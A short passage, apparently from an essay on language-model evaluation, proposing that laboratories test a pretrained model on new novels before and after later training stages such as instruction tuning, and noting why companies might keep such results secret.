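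A cheaper version would still be useful. Laboratories normally train a model on text first and add instruction tuning and reasoning later, so they have large models close to the required state. They could test one on new novels before and after each later stage for a tiny fraction of the cost of training it. The early model would differ from GPT-3 in its training text and design as well as its size. Competitors could also learn from the results which stage of training matters most, which is a good reason for a company to keep them secret. Outside researchers can run the same comparison on open-weight models when the developer publishes both the early and finished versions, but those models are usually smaller than the largest commercial ones.
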